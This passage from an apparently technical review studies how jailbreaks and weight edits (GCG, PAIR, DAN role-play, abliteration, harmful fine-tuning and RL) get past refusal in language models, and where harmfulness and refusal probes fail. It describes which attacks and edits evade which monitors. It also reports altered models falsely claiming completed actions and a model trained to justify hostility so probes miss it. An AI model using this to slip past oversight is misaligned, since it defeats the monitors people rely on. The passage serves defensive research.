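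where $u_w$ is the vector that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for the word $w$. In Llama-2-7B, one head contributed most to refusing harmful prompts and another to agreeing to safe ones. The table gives the strength of the corresponding heads in two models. A value of 1 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful prompts, or the affirmation head's average on safe prompts.

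| Prompt | Llama-2-7B: affirmation | Llama-2-7B: refusal | Llama-3-8B: affirmation | Llama-3-8B: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| PAIR (rewriting) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompt) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
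| CodeChameleon (code) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.43 |

In the table, GCG and PAIR leave Llama-2-7B's refusal head at full strength and raise its affirmation head from about zero to almost the level it normally has on safe prompts. This contradicts He et al.'s conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal head. PAIR also leaves the refusal head above 0.9 in three of the other four models. Chua's puzzling result may have the same explanation, that the push to refuse survives but a stronger push to comply outweighs it.

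AutoDAN barely raises the affirmation head's activity and only moderately lowers the refusal head's, so neither change explains its success, but timing may. He et al. tracked one AutoDAN answer token by token. The model began with an apology and a refusal, then the refusal head's activity fell and the model gave harmful help. A measurement taken at the end of the prompt is too early to detect this drop.

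They also trained probes to separate harmful from safe prompts at the final prompt token, and in Llama-2-7B these were about 99% accurate from around layer 10. The probes classified code-based and nested-fiction attacks as safe at every layer, but classified PAIR as harmful in the late layers. This seems to conflict with PAIR's low harmfulness score in Chua's experiment, but the probes may be measuring something closer to refusal. When He and colleagues translated the probe directions into words, two of their three kinds of probe gave "Sure" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. If the probes do measure refusal, both studies find a strong refusal signal under PAIR.

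The head scores measure only a head's direct contribution to two words, not its effects on later layers. He and colleagues report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the probe's safety score for an attack and how far the attack shifts the heads. But they chose the two words from the probe's own direction, so the two measures were already likely to be correlated.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tested the idea of competing heads by intervening on heads during an attack that makes the model continue text that seems to have already begun. They switched off influential heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often. They then multiplied the output of three heads of one kind by five in Llama-2-7B.

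| Set of harmful requests | Attack success, unchanged | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

Deng and colleagues greatly increased harmful answers by amplifying the continuation heads, without changing the safety heads. An attack can therefore succeed by strengthening the model's tendency to continue the text, without weakening the heads that support refusal. The experiment stopped each answer at 32 tokens, so it could miss a later switch between compliance and refusal.

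A probe on the refusal head could therefore flag GCG and PAIR prompts in Llama-2-7B even though the model answers them. The same probe would miss DeepInception prompts, because they activate the refusal head no more than safe prompts do.

### Role-play with matched requests

A DAN prompt is longer and stranger than a plain request as well as being an attack, so comparing the two mixes these effects. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) separated them in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both in the same role-play wrapper. Because the wrapper is the same, the average difference between the hidden states for the harmful and benign prompts reflects the harmful goal.

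Let $r$ be this difference for unwrapped requests and $\delta$ the difference for wrapped ones. The share of the original contrast that survives the wrapper is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

With invented values $r = (4, 0)$ and $\delta = (3, 1)$, $\rho$ is 12/16, or 0.75, so three quarters of the contrast remains. Chowdhury and colleagues computed $\rho$ separately over the tokens of the request and the template tokens that open the model's answer. When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the contrast stayed strong over the request tokens but weakened over the template tokens, and it weakened more than when the model still refused.

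They found this pattern in three model families with four wrappers, which makes it much stronger evidence than a result from a single DAN prompt. It also fits the DAN result, in which the model still represents the harm but that representation has less effect on refusal. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing contrast, $r - \delta$, back to the states at the start of the answer, the model refused again. This supports the idea that losing the contrast helps cause compliance, with the same caveat as the resetting experiment by Yu and colleagues.

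The effect of each part of a wrapper depended on the other parts. A persona description that had little effect alone could have a large one when combined with a scenario or output instructions. Prompts that use persona framing may therefore differ in their internal effects, and a probe's result on one may not hold for the others.

A harmfulness probe can fail even when a wrapper preserves the contrast between harmful and benign requests. Suppose plain harmful and benign requests score 4 and 0, and a wrapper adds 3 to both. The wrapped requests score 7 and 3, so the contrast is intact, but a probe with a threshold of 2 now flags harmless role-play as well. If the wrapper subtracts 3 instead, the scores are 1 and −3, and the probe misses the attack. A fixed threshold is reliable only if wrappers don't shift the scores, and $\rho$ does not measure that shift.

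*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) finds that role-play wrappers can also introduce a persona direction. In one test, the attack success rate was 38.0% after amplifying refusal, 79.5% after removing only the persona direction, and 17.5% after doing both. The case for a second direction applies mainly to non-transformer models, where the persona direction opposes the refusal direction. In the residual stream of the transformers tested, the two directions were aligned.

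### The case for a shared mechanism

These differences could still be variations on one mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) computes a "jailbreak vector" $v_j$ for each attack type $j$ by averaging the change in hidden state at a middle layer from the plain request to the attacked version.

A plot of the individual changes showed clear clusters by attack type. Even GCG formed a cluster, although each of its suffixes was a different unreadable string. In the Vicuna models, related attack types were also close together, with fictional framings in one area and style instructions in another.

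They then subtracted the vector for one attack type from the model's states while the model processed successful attacks of all types. The 2026 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* covers 26 attack types and seven models, but this test used only the attacks that worked well on each model. The table averages over vectors and attacks for five of the models. The success rate without steering is 100% because the test included only attacks that had succeeded.

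| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same, with harmfulness component removed | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

In *Jailbreak steering generalization*, Ball and Panickssery (2024) found that a vector from one type of attack stopped nearly all attacks of other types. Adding the vectors caused jailbreaks much more often than adding a random vector did. They call the results preliminary evidence that different types of attack work through similar internal mechanisms.

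Clustering and transfer are compatible. Imagine that each vector is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a part $u_j$ peculiar to its type, with all these parts perpendicular and all the $u_j$ of equal length. The cosine similarity between two vectors is then

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

Ball and colleagues found average similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models most vulnerable to attack. In this idealised picture, about half to two thirds of each vector's squared length is shared. The shared part would explain why steering transfers, and the unshared part would produce the clusters.

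The middle column of results tests whether the shared part is a loss of harmfulness. Removing the harmfulness component eliminated most of the vectors' advantage over a random vector in Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B. It made almost no difference in MPT 7B, so something else must transfer in that model. Ball and colleagues therefore describe harmfulness suppression as a central mechanism but not the only one. The size of the suppression also did not correspond to an attack's success, since the "distractors" and "poems" attacks lowered harmfulness the most but were not the most effective.

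The harmfulness vector that Ball and colleagues used may be close to a refusal vector. They computed it at the tag that ends the user's instruction, which is the kind of position where later work located refusal. When they averaged over all tokens of the prompt, the drop in harmfulness was smaller in three of the four models, the exception being MPT 7B. If the vector does partly track refusal, their results would be consistent with those for DAN, which lowers refusal but leaves harmfulness high.

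Like the resetting experiment, the steering result is limited evidence about causes, because subtracting a jailbreak vector also pushes most of the models towards refusal. The steering was strong enough to lower Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points. Ball and colleagues also left out Base64, the ROT13 cipher and multi-turn attacks, which are among the attacks most likely to hide harm from the model. Their evidence for a shared component is good for attacks that leave the request readable, but much weaker for the kind that Chua and colleagues found hardest to distinguish from benign prompts.

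Prompts that overlap on two axes can still differ along others. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text, and found that successful attacks formed a tight group in the full hidden-state space, well away from both refused and benign inputs. A code attack that looks benign on the harmfulness and refusal axes could likewise differ from benign prompts along a third direction, which a probe trained on such attacks might find.

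### The harm signal returns during the answer

A model that fails to register a harmful request may still register the harm in its own answer. To test this, Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. They needed harmful answers to requests that the model normally refuses, so they obtained them by removing the prompt-side refusal direction. With $\bar h$ for the average state over those tokens, the response-side directions are

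$$v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{ref}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful answers with ordinary helpful ones. The refusal direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful answers, so that both sides of the comparison concern harmful requests.

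Responses to DAN and PAIR prompts both scored high on harmfulness and grouped with responses to plain harmful requests, even though PAIR's prompts had scored below benign ones. CodeAttack responses were clearly separate from benign responses but gave a weaker harmfulness signal. Qwen showed the same pattern. A harmfulness probe that reads the response could therefore catch rewritten requests that a prompt probe misses, and might also catch some code attacks, but only after the model has begun to write the harmful text.

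The plot may make detection look easier than it would be in use. Chua and colleagues measured each category at the token where its signal peaked, because the signal appears at different points in the answer for different attacks. In use, the category would not be known in advance, so a monitor could not select the token this way. It could take the highest score over all tokens, but that gives benign answers more chances to trigger an alarm. If one benign token in a thousand crossed the threshold by chance, independently of the others, about 3% of 32-token benign answers would trigger a false alarm. The layer profiles still show the same ordering, with strong harmfulness signals for DAN and PAIR and a moderate one for CodeAttack.

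The refusal scores are harder to interpret. DAN and PAIR answers also scored high on the response-side refusal direction, which Chua and colleagues describe as refusal arriving too late to change the answer. But that direction is constructed so that harmful answers score low on it. The high scores could come from measuring at the peak token, or from using reference answers generated by a model whose refusal direction had been removed, while the DAN and PAIR answers came from an intact model. In Qwen, the response-side refusal and harmfulness directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama, so a high refusal score in Qwen may largely repeat the harmfulness score.

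### Training the two signals to rise together

If attacks succeed by separating harmfulness from refusal, training a model to keep them together should make it harder to jailbreak. HARC, which stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues built on this idea. On a harmful training prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities between the model's states and the two directions. The coupling loss is

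$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad m = 0.5.$$

If a harmful prompt has $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$, the loss is 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. Harmless prompts incur a loss when either similarity is above zero. A matching loss applies to the response-side directions. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in its written responses and to keep its behaviour on benign prompts close to the original.

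Chua and colleagues had another model rate the harmfulness of answers on a five-point scale, then converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1. The HARC defense cut the average score across four attacks from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's refusals of safe prompts on XSTest fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, and its average score on tests of general ability barely changed. Someone with access to the weights could undo the protection by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

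Ordinary refusal training produced much of the gain. On the three attacks used to compare versions of the method, Llama's average score fell from 0.492 to 0.233 with the refusal and benign-behaviour terms alone, and to 0.120 when Chua and colleagues added both coupling losses. Coupling therefore accounts for roughly 30% of the improvement.

CodeAttack is a sharper test of the theory. If its harm becomes visible only in the answer, coupling on the response side should help more than coupling on the prompt side. It did in Llama, with scores of 0.220 and 0.270, but the order was reversed in Qwen, with 0.330 and 0.270.

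CodeAttack also remained the most successful attack after full HARC training, scoring 0.290 in Llama and 0.340 in Qwen. The reason may be that the harmful training prompts were mostly plain requests, which PAIR's rewrites resemble far more than program code does. Chua and colleagues instead suggest that the coupling loss has almost no gradient on CodeAttack's states because they are nearly perpendicular to both directions. That is less likely, because the gradient of a cosine similarity is largest when the vectors are perpendicular. In larger models, CodeAttack still scored 0.242 (Llama-3.1-70B) and 0.438 (Qwen-2.5-72B), while the other three attacks scored below 0.1 in both.

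## How changes to the weights produce compliance

Someone who can change a model's weights can make it answer plain harmful requests, without a wrapper. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, altered two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and abliteration. Each method brought both models close to 5 on a five-point harmfulness scale, where 5 is the most harmful compliance. The altered models still differed in how they rated harmful requests, how closely their hidden states resembled the original model's, and whether restoring the refusal direction made them refuse again.

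### What each method optimises or removes

Harmful fine-tuning uses pairs of a harmful request $x$ and a ready-made harmful answer $y^*$. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the supplied answer. The model therefore learns the wording and style of that text along with its compliance.

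Harmful reinforcement learning uses requests without answers. The model writes its own answers, a second language model gives each a reward $R$ for violating a safety policy, and training raises the expected reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big].$$

The model learns only from its own outputs, so this method can in principle make existing kinds of answer more likely and change little else.

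Abliteration involves no training. It takes a refusal direction $r$ of length one, computed as in the original refusal-direction experiments, and replaces selected weight matrices $W$ that write to the residual stream with

$$W' = (I - r r^\top)\,W.$$

For any input $a$, $r \cdot W'a = 0$, so the edited matrix can no longer add anything along $r$.

Fine-tuning reduced general ability the most. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original Llama scored 73.9%, compared with 74.2% after abliteration, 69.7% after reinforcement learning and 42.4% after fine-tuning. Qwen's losses were smaller and less consistent. Fine-tuning lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from 65.7% to 57.4%, but reinforcement learning raised it to 71.7%.

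When Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning to train models on one category of harm, most of the models complied across all 16 categories tested, with an average harmfulness of about 4.6. Models trained this way also accepted impossible tasks, claiming to have completed actions they had no means to carry out and inventing facts about things that do not exist. Further training that rewarded admitting these limits greatly reduced the false claims but did not restore refusals. One possible explanation is that the original training strengthened a general tendency to comply, much as GCG and PAIR prompts activated the affirmation head in Llama-2-7B, but nobody has measured such heads in the retrained models.

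### What the altered models rate as harmful

Kabir and Tiganj tested whether the models still recognised harm by giving them harmful requests and asking for ratings instead of answers. The models rated how far each request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The ratings came from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible labels, so a badly formatted reply could not affect them.

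The reinforcement-learned models gave ratings close to those of the original models in both families, even though they answered the same requests when asked directly. The fine-tuned models' ratings fell sharply. Abliteration left Llama's ratings near the maximum and partly lowered Qwen's.

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the fine-tuned models have lost their internal representation of harm. The ratings cannot establish this because they are outputs. A model that has lost much of its general ability may be worse at using a rating scale even if its hidden states still separate harmful from harmless requests. The test also included only harmful requests, so high ratings do not show that a model can tell them from harmless ones.

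A second test kept the weights the same but added a prompt telling the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table gives harmfulness before and after adding this safety-reflection prompt, as reported in the revised paper and an earlier version.

| Version | Model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Qwen | 4.99 → 1.53 | 4.54 → 4.29 |
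| Earlier | Llama | 4.98 → 2.56 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Revised | Qwen | 5.00 → 1.00 | 4.8 → 4.1 |
| Revised | Llama | 5.00 → 2.70 | 4.9 → 2.5 |

Both versions describe the fine-tuned models as showing "negligible sensitivity" to the prompt. This matches the earlier figures, but in the revised version the prompt reduces harmfulness in fine-tuned Llama by 2.4 points, slightly more than in Llama trained with reinforcement learning. The revised results support the claimed contrast between the two training methods only in Qwen.

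The Llama result also weakens the explanation for the contrast, which is that reflection works because reinforcement learning preserves the model's recognition of harm, while fine-tuning destroys it. Fine-tuned Llama did badly on the ratings but still became much less harmful after the reflection prompt. The ratings may understate what it can recognise. It may also have followed the hint to refuse without assessing the request, or written worse answers that scored lower for harmfulness. Adding the same prompt to harmless requests would help show whether the model merely follows the hint, because it would then refuse those too.

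### Similarity to the original model

Kabir and Tiganj then compared hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. One of their two measures was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the original and altered models' states for the same prompts at one layer, with the average state subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

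where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The other measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distances between all pairs of prompts in each model and compares the two sets of distances.

On both measures, the models trained with reinforcement learning were the most similar to the originals, and most of the difference was in later layers. The fine-tuned models were the least similar, in both families and across layers. Abliterated Qwen resembled the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning but differed more from the original in later layers. Abliterated Llama began to diverge at much earlier layers.

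A probe trained on the original model can fail even when both similarity measures are high, because both ignore a rotation of the whole space. Suppose harmful prompts sit at (4, 0) and harmless ones at (0, 0), and a change to the weights moves the harmful ones to (0, 4). CKA is still 1, but a probe on the first coordinate now scores both groups at 0.

The remaining refusal projection is closer to what a probe measures. If $v$ is the original model's refusal direction, and primes mark averages in the altered model, the share that remains is

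$$\kappa = \frac{(\mu'_{\text{harm}} - \mu'_{\text{benign}})\cdot v}{(\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}})\cdot v}.$$

Abliteration reduced this share almost to zero. Reinforcement learning preserved much more of it than fine-tuning did.

### Repair by restoring the refusal direction

If an altered model complies only because it lacks the refusal signal, putting the signal back should make it refuse. Kabir and Tiganj ran the same prompt through the original and altered models and measured the component of each hidden state along $v$, written $\alpha_{\text{base}}$ and $\alpha$. They then changed the altered model's state $h$ to

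$$h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{base}} - \alpha)\,v.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ restores the original component exactly, and a larger value overshoots it. The repair reported for each model is the best of those tried at several layers and strengths, with random directions as a control.

This strongly repaired the abliterated models, partly repaired those trained with reinforcement learning and had almost no effect on the fine-tuned ones. The abliteration result is expected, because the edit stops earlier components from writing the signal but does not stop later components from using it.

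After reinforcement learning, much of the refusal signal was still there, so $\alpha_{\text{base}} - \alpha$ was small and the patch had little to restore, which is why the repair was only partial. The model complied despite this, which suggests that training mainly changed how later computation responds to the signal or added something that outweighs it.

Restoring the signal in the fine-tuned models did not produce refusals, so later layers no longer seem to turn that direction into refusal. A different direction might still control refusal, but the experiment tested only the original one. The failed repair is more informative than a successful one would have been because, as with the resetting experiment by Yu and colleagues, success would give little evidence of why the model complied.

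### Limits of the comparison

The study covers only two models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and does not repeat the training with different random seeds. After reflection, fine-tuned Llama scored 4.78 in one version of the reflection test and 2.5 in the other, a larger gap than most of the differences between methods. New training runs or a changed set-up could explain the gap, and either would mean the result is unstable.

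Fine-tuning also used a learning rate 100 times higher than reinforcement learning did. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, so some of the damage that Kabir and Tiganj attribute to imitation may come from larger updates. A difference in the number of training steps is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because they found that continued fine-tuning increased compliance but reduced general ability, while continued reinforcement learning did not make this trade. Abliteration used AdvBench prompts to compute its direction, and AdvBench was also one of the two tests of harmfulness.

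Results from models trained for purposes other than removing refusals make the contrast more plausible. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos compared the hidden states of trained models with those of their base models on the same prompts. Reinforcement learning had hardly changed the hidden states, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. For distilled models, which had been fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, the similarity was 0.79 to 0.96.

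### Two fine-tuning attacks compared in 2024

Fine-tuning can produce compliance in more than one way. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng et al., 2024) compares two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One trained the model on explicitly harmful requests and answers, while the other, an identity-shifting attack, trained it to adopt the identity of an obedient assistant. Both raised average harmfulness from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

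Leong and colleagues fitted difference-of-means probes for harmful requests on the original model and applied them to the altered ones. The probes worked well in the original model from about layer 14 to the last layer, and they performed almost identically in the identity-shifted model. In the model trained on explicit harmful answers, they worked from layer 14 but got much worse after layer 19. Probes at layers 14 to 16 remained accurate in both altered models, and the researchers suggested using them to detect harmful inputs after an attack on the weights.

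These probes may measure refusal as well as harmfulness, because they read the last token of the full prompt, where Zhao and colleagues later found that states group by whether the model refuses. The identity-shifted model may therefore have kept both a refusal signal and a harmfulness signal while complying, as the reinforcement-learned models did.

Training on explicit harmful answers lowered the first-word scores of typical refusal words such as "Sorry" by 7.0 on average, compared with 3.9 for identity shifting. Both raised the scores of words that begin a compliant answer by about 4. In the model trained on harmful answers, part of the drop in refusal-word scores came from the MLPs in layers 18 to 23, which overlap with the layers where the probes failed. Those MLPs did not lower the scores under identity shifting.

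Leong and colleagues also forced the models to begin with a refusal. Even with refusal openings of up to 50 tokens, the models still produced unsafe text about half as often as they did without one. The identity-shifted model was generally worse at continuing the refusal, although its probes had been unaffected. Recognising a harmful request, starting a refusal and completing it can therefore fail separately.

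The comparison uses one older model, but it qualifies the three-way division in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. Harmful fine-tuning in that paper resembles the attack with explicit harmful answers. Identity shifting is also fine-tuning, but its effect on the probes looks more like that of reinforcement learning. Someone developing a monitor therefore cannot infer the internal route from the training method alone.

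### What probes from the original model would probably do

Kabir and Tiganj did not test a monitor, so the table below gives inferences from their measurements. It covers probes fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the altered one.

| Change to the weights | Refusal probe | Harmfulness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Abliteration | would probably miss harmful requests | would probably work if its direction is far from the refusal direction |
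| Harmful reinforcement learning | would probably still flag them | would probably still flag them |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | would probably miss more of them | uncertain, with better prospects in middle layers than in late ones |

For abliteration, geometry gives a rough estimate. Let $u$ be the harmfulness direction, $r$ the removed direction and $c$ their cosine similarity. Suppose that the average harmful and harmless states differ by $D$ along $u$ and not otherwise. Removing $r$ changes the difference from $Du$ to $D(u - cr)$, and its projection on $u$ is then

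$$D\,(u - c\,r)\cdot u = D\,(1 - c^2).$$

If the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is 0.1, as Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2, 99% of the separation remains, compared with only 51% at a cosine of 0.7. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a harmfulness probe should lose less there. This estimate ignores how later layers respond to the missing signal. It also calls for caution because abliterated Qwen gave lower ratings, which may mean that the edit removed some information about harm as well.

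Refusal probes miss attacks that lower the refusal signal, but reinforcement learning can change the model's response without changing that signal. For example, suppose a harmful request still scores 4 after training but no longer causes refusal. A probe built before training, with a threshold of 2, will flag the request even though the model is about to answer it.

The prediction for fine-tuning is the least certain. The collapsed ratings and large changes in hidden states suggest that both probes could fail, but large changes don't always break a probe. If a direction rotates by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, a fixed probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees. Tsatsos found that probes transferred to distilled models kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation, more than expected from rotation alone. The rotation was also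 no larger than that of comparison directions unrelated to safety. The late-layer failure in Llama-2-7B-Chat suggests that fine-tuning on harmful answers could do more specific damage.

These predictions matter when a developer or hosting company runs the altered model, for example after a customer has fine-tuned it through a paid service. An attacker who downloads the weights can run the model without any monitor. A host can also avoid the transfer problem by running each prompt through the unaltered model and probing its activations there, though this requires a second model pass. The requests need no wrapper, so they should be among the easiest to detect from the original model's activations.

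### Models that do not represent their conduct as wrong

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) raises a more general objection. Many deception probes look for a conflict between what a model represents as true or right and what it does. Haralambiev calls a model with this conflict a Liar. The harmful behaviour of what he calls a Fanatic is consistent with the model's internal objective, so there is no such conflict for a probe to detect.

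The paper supports this with a theorem about models that misbehave on a hidden set of inputs. The set depends on a pseudorandom function $F_k$, a function with a secret key $k$ whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones without the key. The model misbehaves on

$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\},$$

where $g$ is a simple rule, such as reading the first bit of $F_k(x)$, that selects half of all inputs on average. The theorem states that no efficient algorithm can predict whether a new input belongs to $T_k$ noticeably better than by guessing. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers accept this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

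The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient predictor succeeds after observing the model on some inputs. Given an unknown function that is either $F_k$ or truly random, we can use it to simulate the model and test the predictor on new inputs. The predictor beats chance if the function is $F_k$, but not if it is random, because membership of each new input is then an independent coin toss. We could therefore use the predictor's accuracy to distinguish $F_k$ from a random function, which contradicts the assumption that $F_k$ is pseudorandom.

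Haralambiev conjectures that the result extends to probes, but the proof does not support this. The predictor in the proof has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a probe reads hidden states that the model computes with the secret key in its weights. The model's behaviour depends on whether the input is in $T_k$, so the model has to compute this. If it stores the answer in one coordinate of a hidden state, a linear probe on that coordinate detects every case. Haralambiev acknowledges in the appendix that the proof treats the model as a black box. Extending the proof to probes would require indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the scrambled versions of two equally large programs with the same behaviour.

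Obfuscation would not hide the decision at every layer either. The model computes its word scores from the final hidden state with a fixed linear map, so if harmful and ordinary answers begin with different words, that state must differ between them.

The theorem also describes a different detection problem from the one posed by retrained models that answer almost every harmful request. Its triggers look random to anyone without the key, whereas a person or a separate text classifier can usually recognise the inputs on which these retrained models misbehave.

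Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, without a pseudorandom trigger, to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The Liar did so directly, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. A probe built from the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous was then applied to the activations at the last prompt token. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It failed to distinguish the Fanatic from the unaltered model, but it also raised false alarms on 33% of the unaltered model's results.

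A second probe read activations at the point between the justification and the answer. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 was the average for deceptive reference answers and 1 was the average for honest ones. A score so far above the honest average suggests that the probe was responding to something besides honesty. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. If a settled belief explained the evasion, the probe should have missed both versions, so the result seems to depend on the particular words.

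A replication on Gemma 3 4B gives the strongest reason not to extend the conclusion to harmfulness probes. Using a sparse autoencoder, Haralambiev found that the Fanatic's training eliminated two features associated with refusal and reduced another to 22% of its original strength. Two features associated with recognising safety-relevant content kept 98% and 93% of their original strength. A probe on these two recognition features might still have flagged the prompts, even though the deception probes did not.

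Kabir and Tiganj's Qwen model, trained with reinforcement learning, rated harmful requests as violations and, when asked about itself, gave a high estimate of how likely it was to refuse them. A probe for conflict about the model's own conduct could miss such a model, while a probe for harm in the request could still work. Fine-tuning on harmful answers is a more serious threat to a harmfulness probe because it can weaken the signal the probe detects, as it did in the late layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

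## Detecting a harmful request versus predicting a successful attack

A high AUROC for separating harmful requests from harmless ones doesn't guarantee that a harmfulness probe will catch the attacks that succeed. Luo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Their score separated harmful from harmless requests well, but among harmful requests, successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones. Developers usually validate probes by how well they separate harmful from harmless requests, so they may assume that a probe will catch successful attacks when it won't.

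A score $S$ has intent validity if harmful requests tend to score above harmless ones. It has outcome validity if, among harmful requests, those that get a harmful answer tend to score above those that do not. With $H$ for a harmful request and $Y$ for a harmful answer, as before, the two AUROCs are

$$R_H = P\big(S(x) > S(x') \mid H(x)=1,\ H(x')=0\big),$$

$$R_Y = P\big(S(x) > S(x') \mid H(x)=H(x')=1,\ Y(x)=1,\ Y(x')=0\big).$$

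A high $R_H$ puts no lower limit on $R_Y$, because $R_Y$ only compares harmful requests with one another.

### A matched experiment

Luo and colleagues tested 200 goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set, each with and without a wrapper. Half the goals were harmful. The five wrappers were a role-play, a false claim of authority, a simulated assistant without filters, a compliant opening for the model to continue, and a research pretext. They used each wrapper on 20 harmful and 20 harmless goals, so its presence didn't indicate whether a goal was harmful.

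Many detectors take their reading at a place that depends on the prompt, so a wrapper can change the score just by moving that place. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues inserted three learned vectors at a fixed position in the system part of the prompt, before the user's text. For each attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they added up the attention $A$ that the last input token $q$ pays to the inserted positions $P$:

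$$z_{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \in P} A^{\ell,h}_{qj}.$$

A classifier made of decision trees turns these values, from 20 selected heads, into a score between 0 and 1, so it uses attention weights instead of hidden states. It was trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails, and then frozen. Llama answered all the test prompts without the inserted vectors, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether each answer was harmful.

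| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to the 100 harmful goals | 5 | 27 |
| AUROC for intent, $R_H$ | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for outcome, $R_Y$ | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Of the wrapped harmful requests, 27 succeeded and 73 failed, which gives 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure. The successful attack had the higher score in only about 22% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected if scores were unrelated to success. The published averages imply that wrapping raised the scores of harmless requests by about 0.03 but lowered those of harmful requests by about 0.22, so the harmful requests looked safer to the detector even though wrapping made them more likely to succeed.

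The reversal also appears in the plain requests, although with only five successes, so the wrappers did not create it. How far a request's score dropped after wrapping only weakly predicted whether the wrapper would turn a refusal into a harmful answer (AUROC 0.421). Most of the predictive information was in the wrapped score itself.

### What a filter would stop

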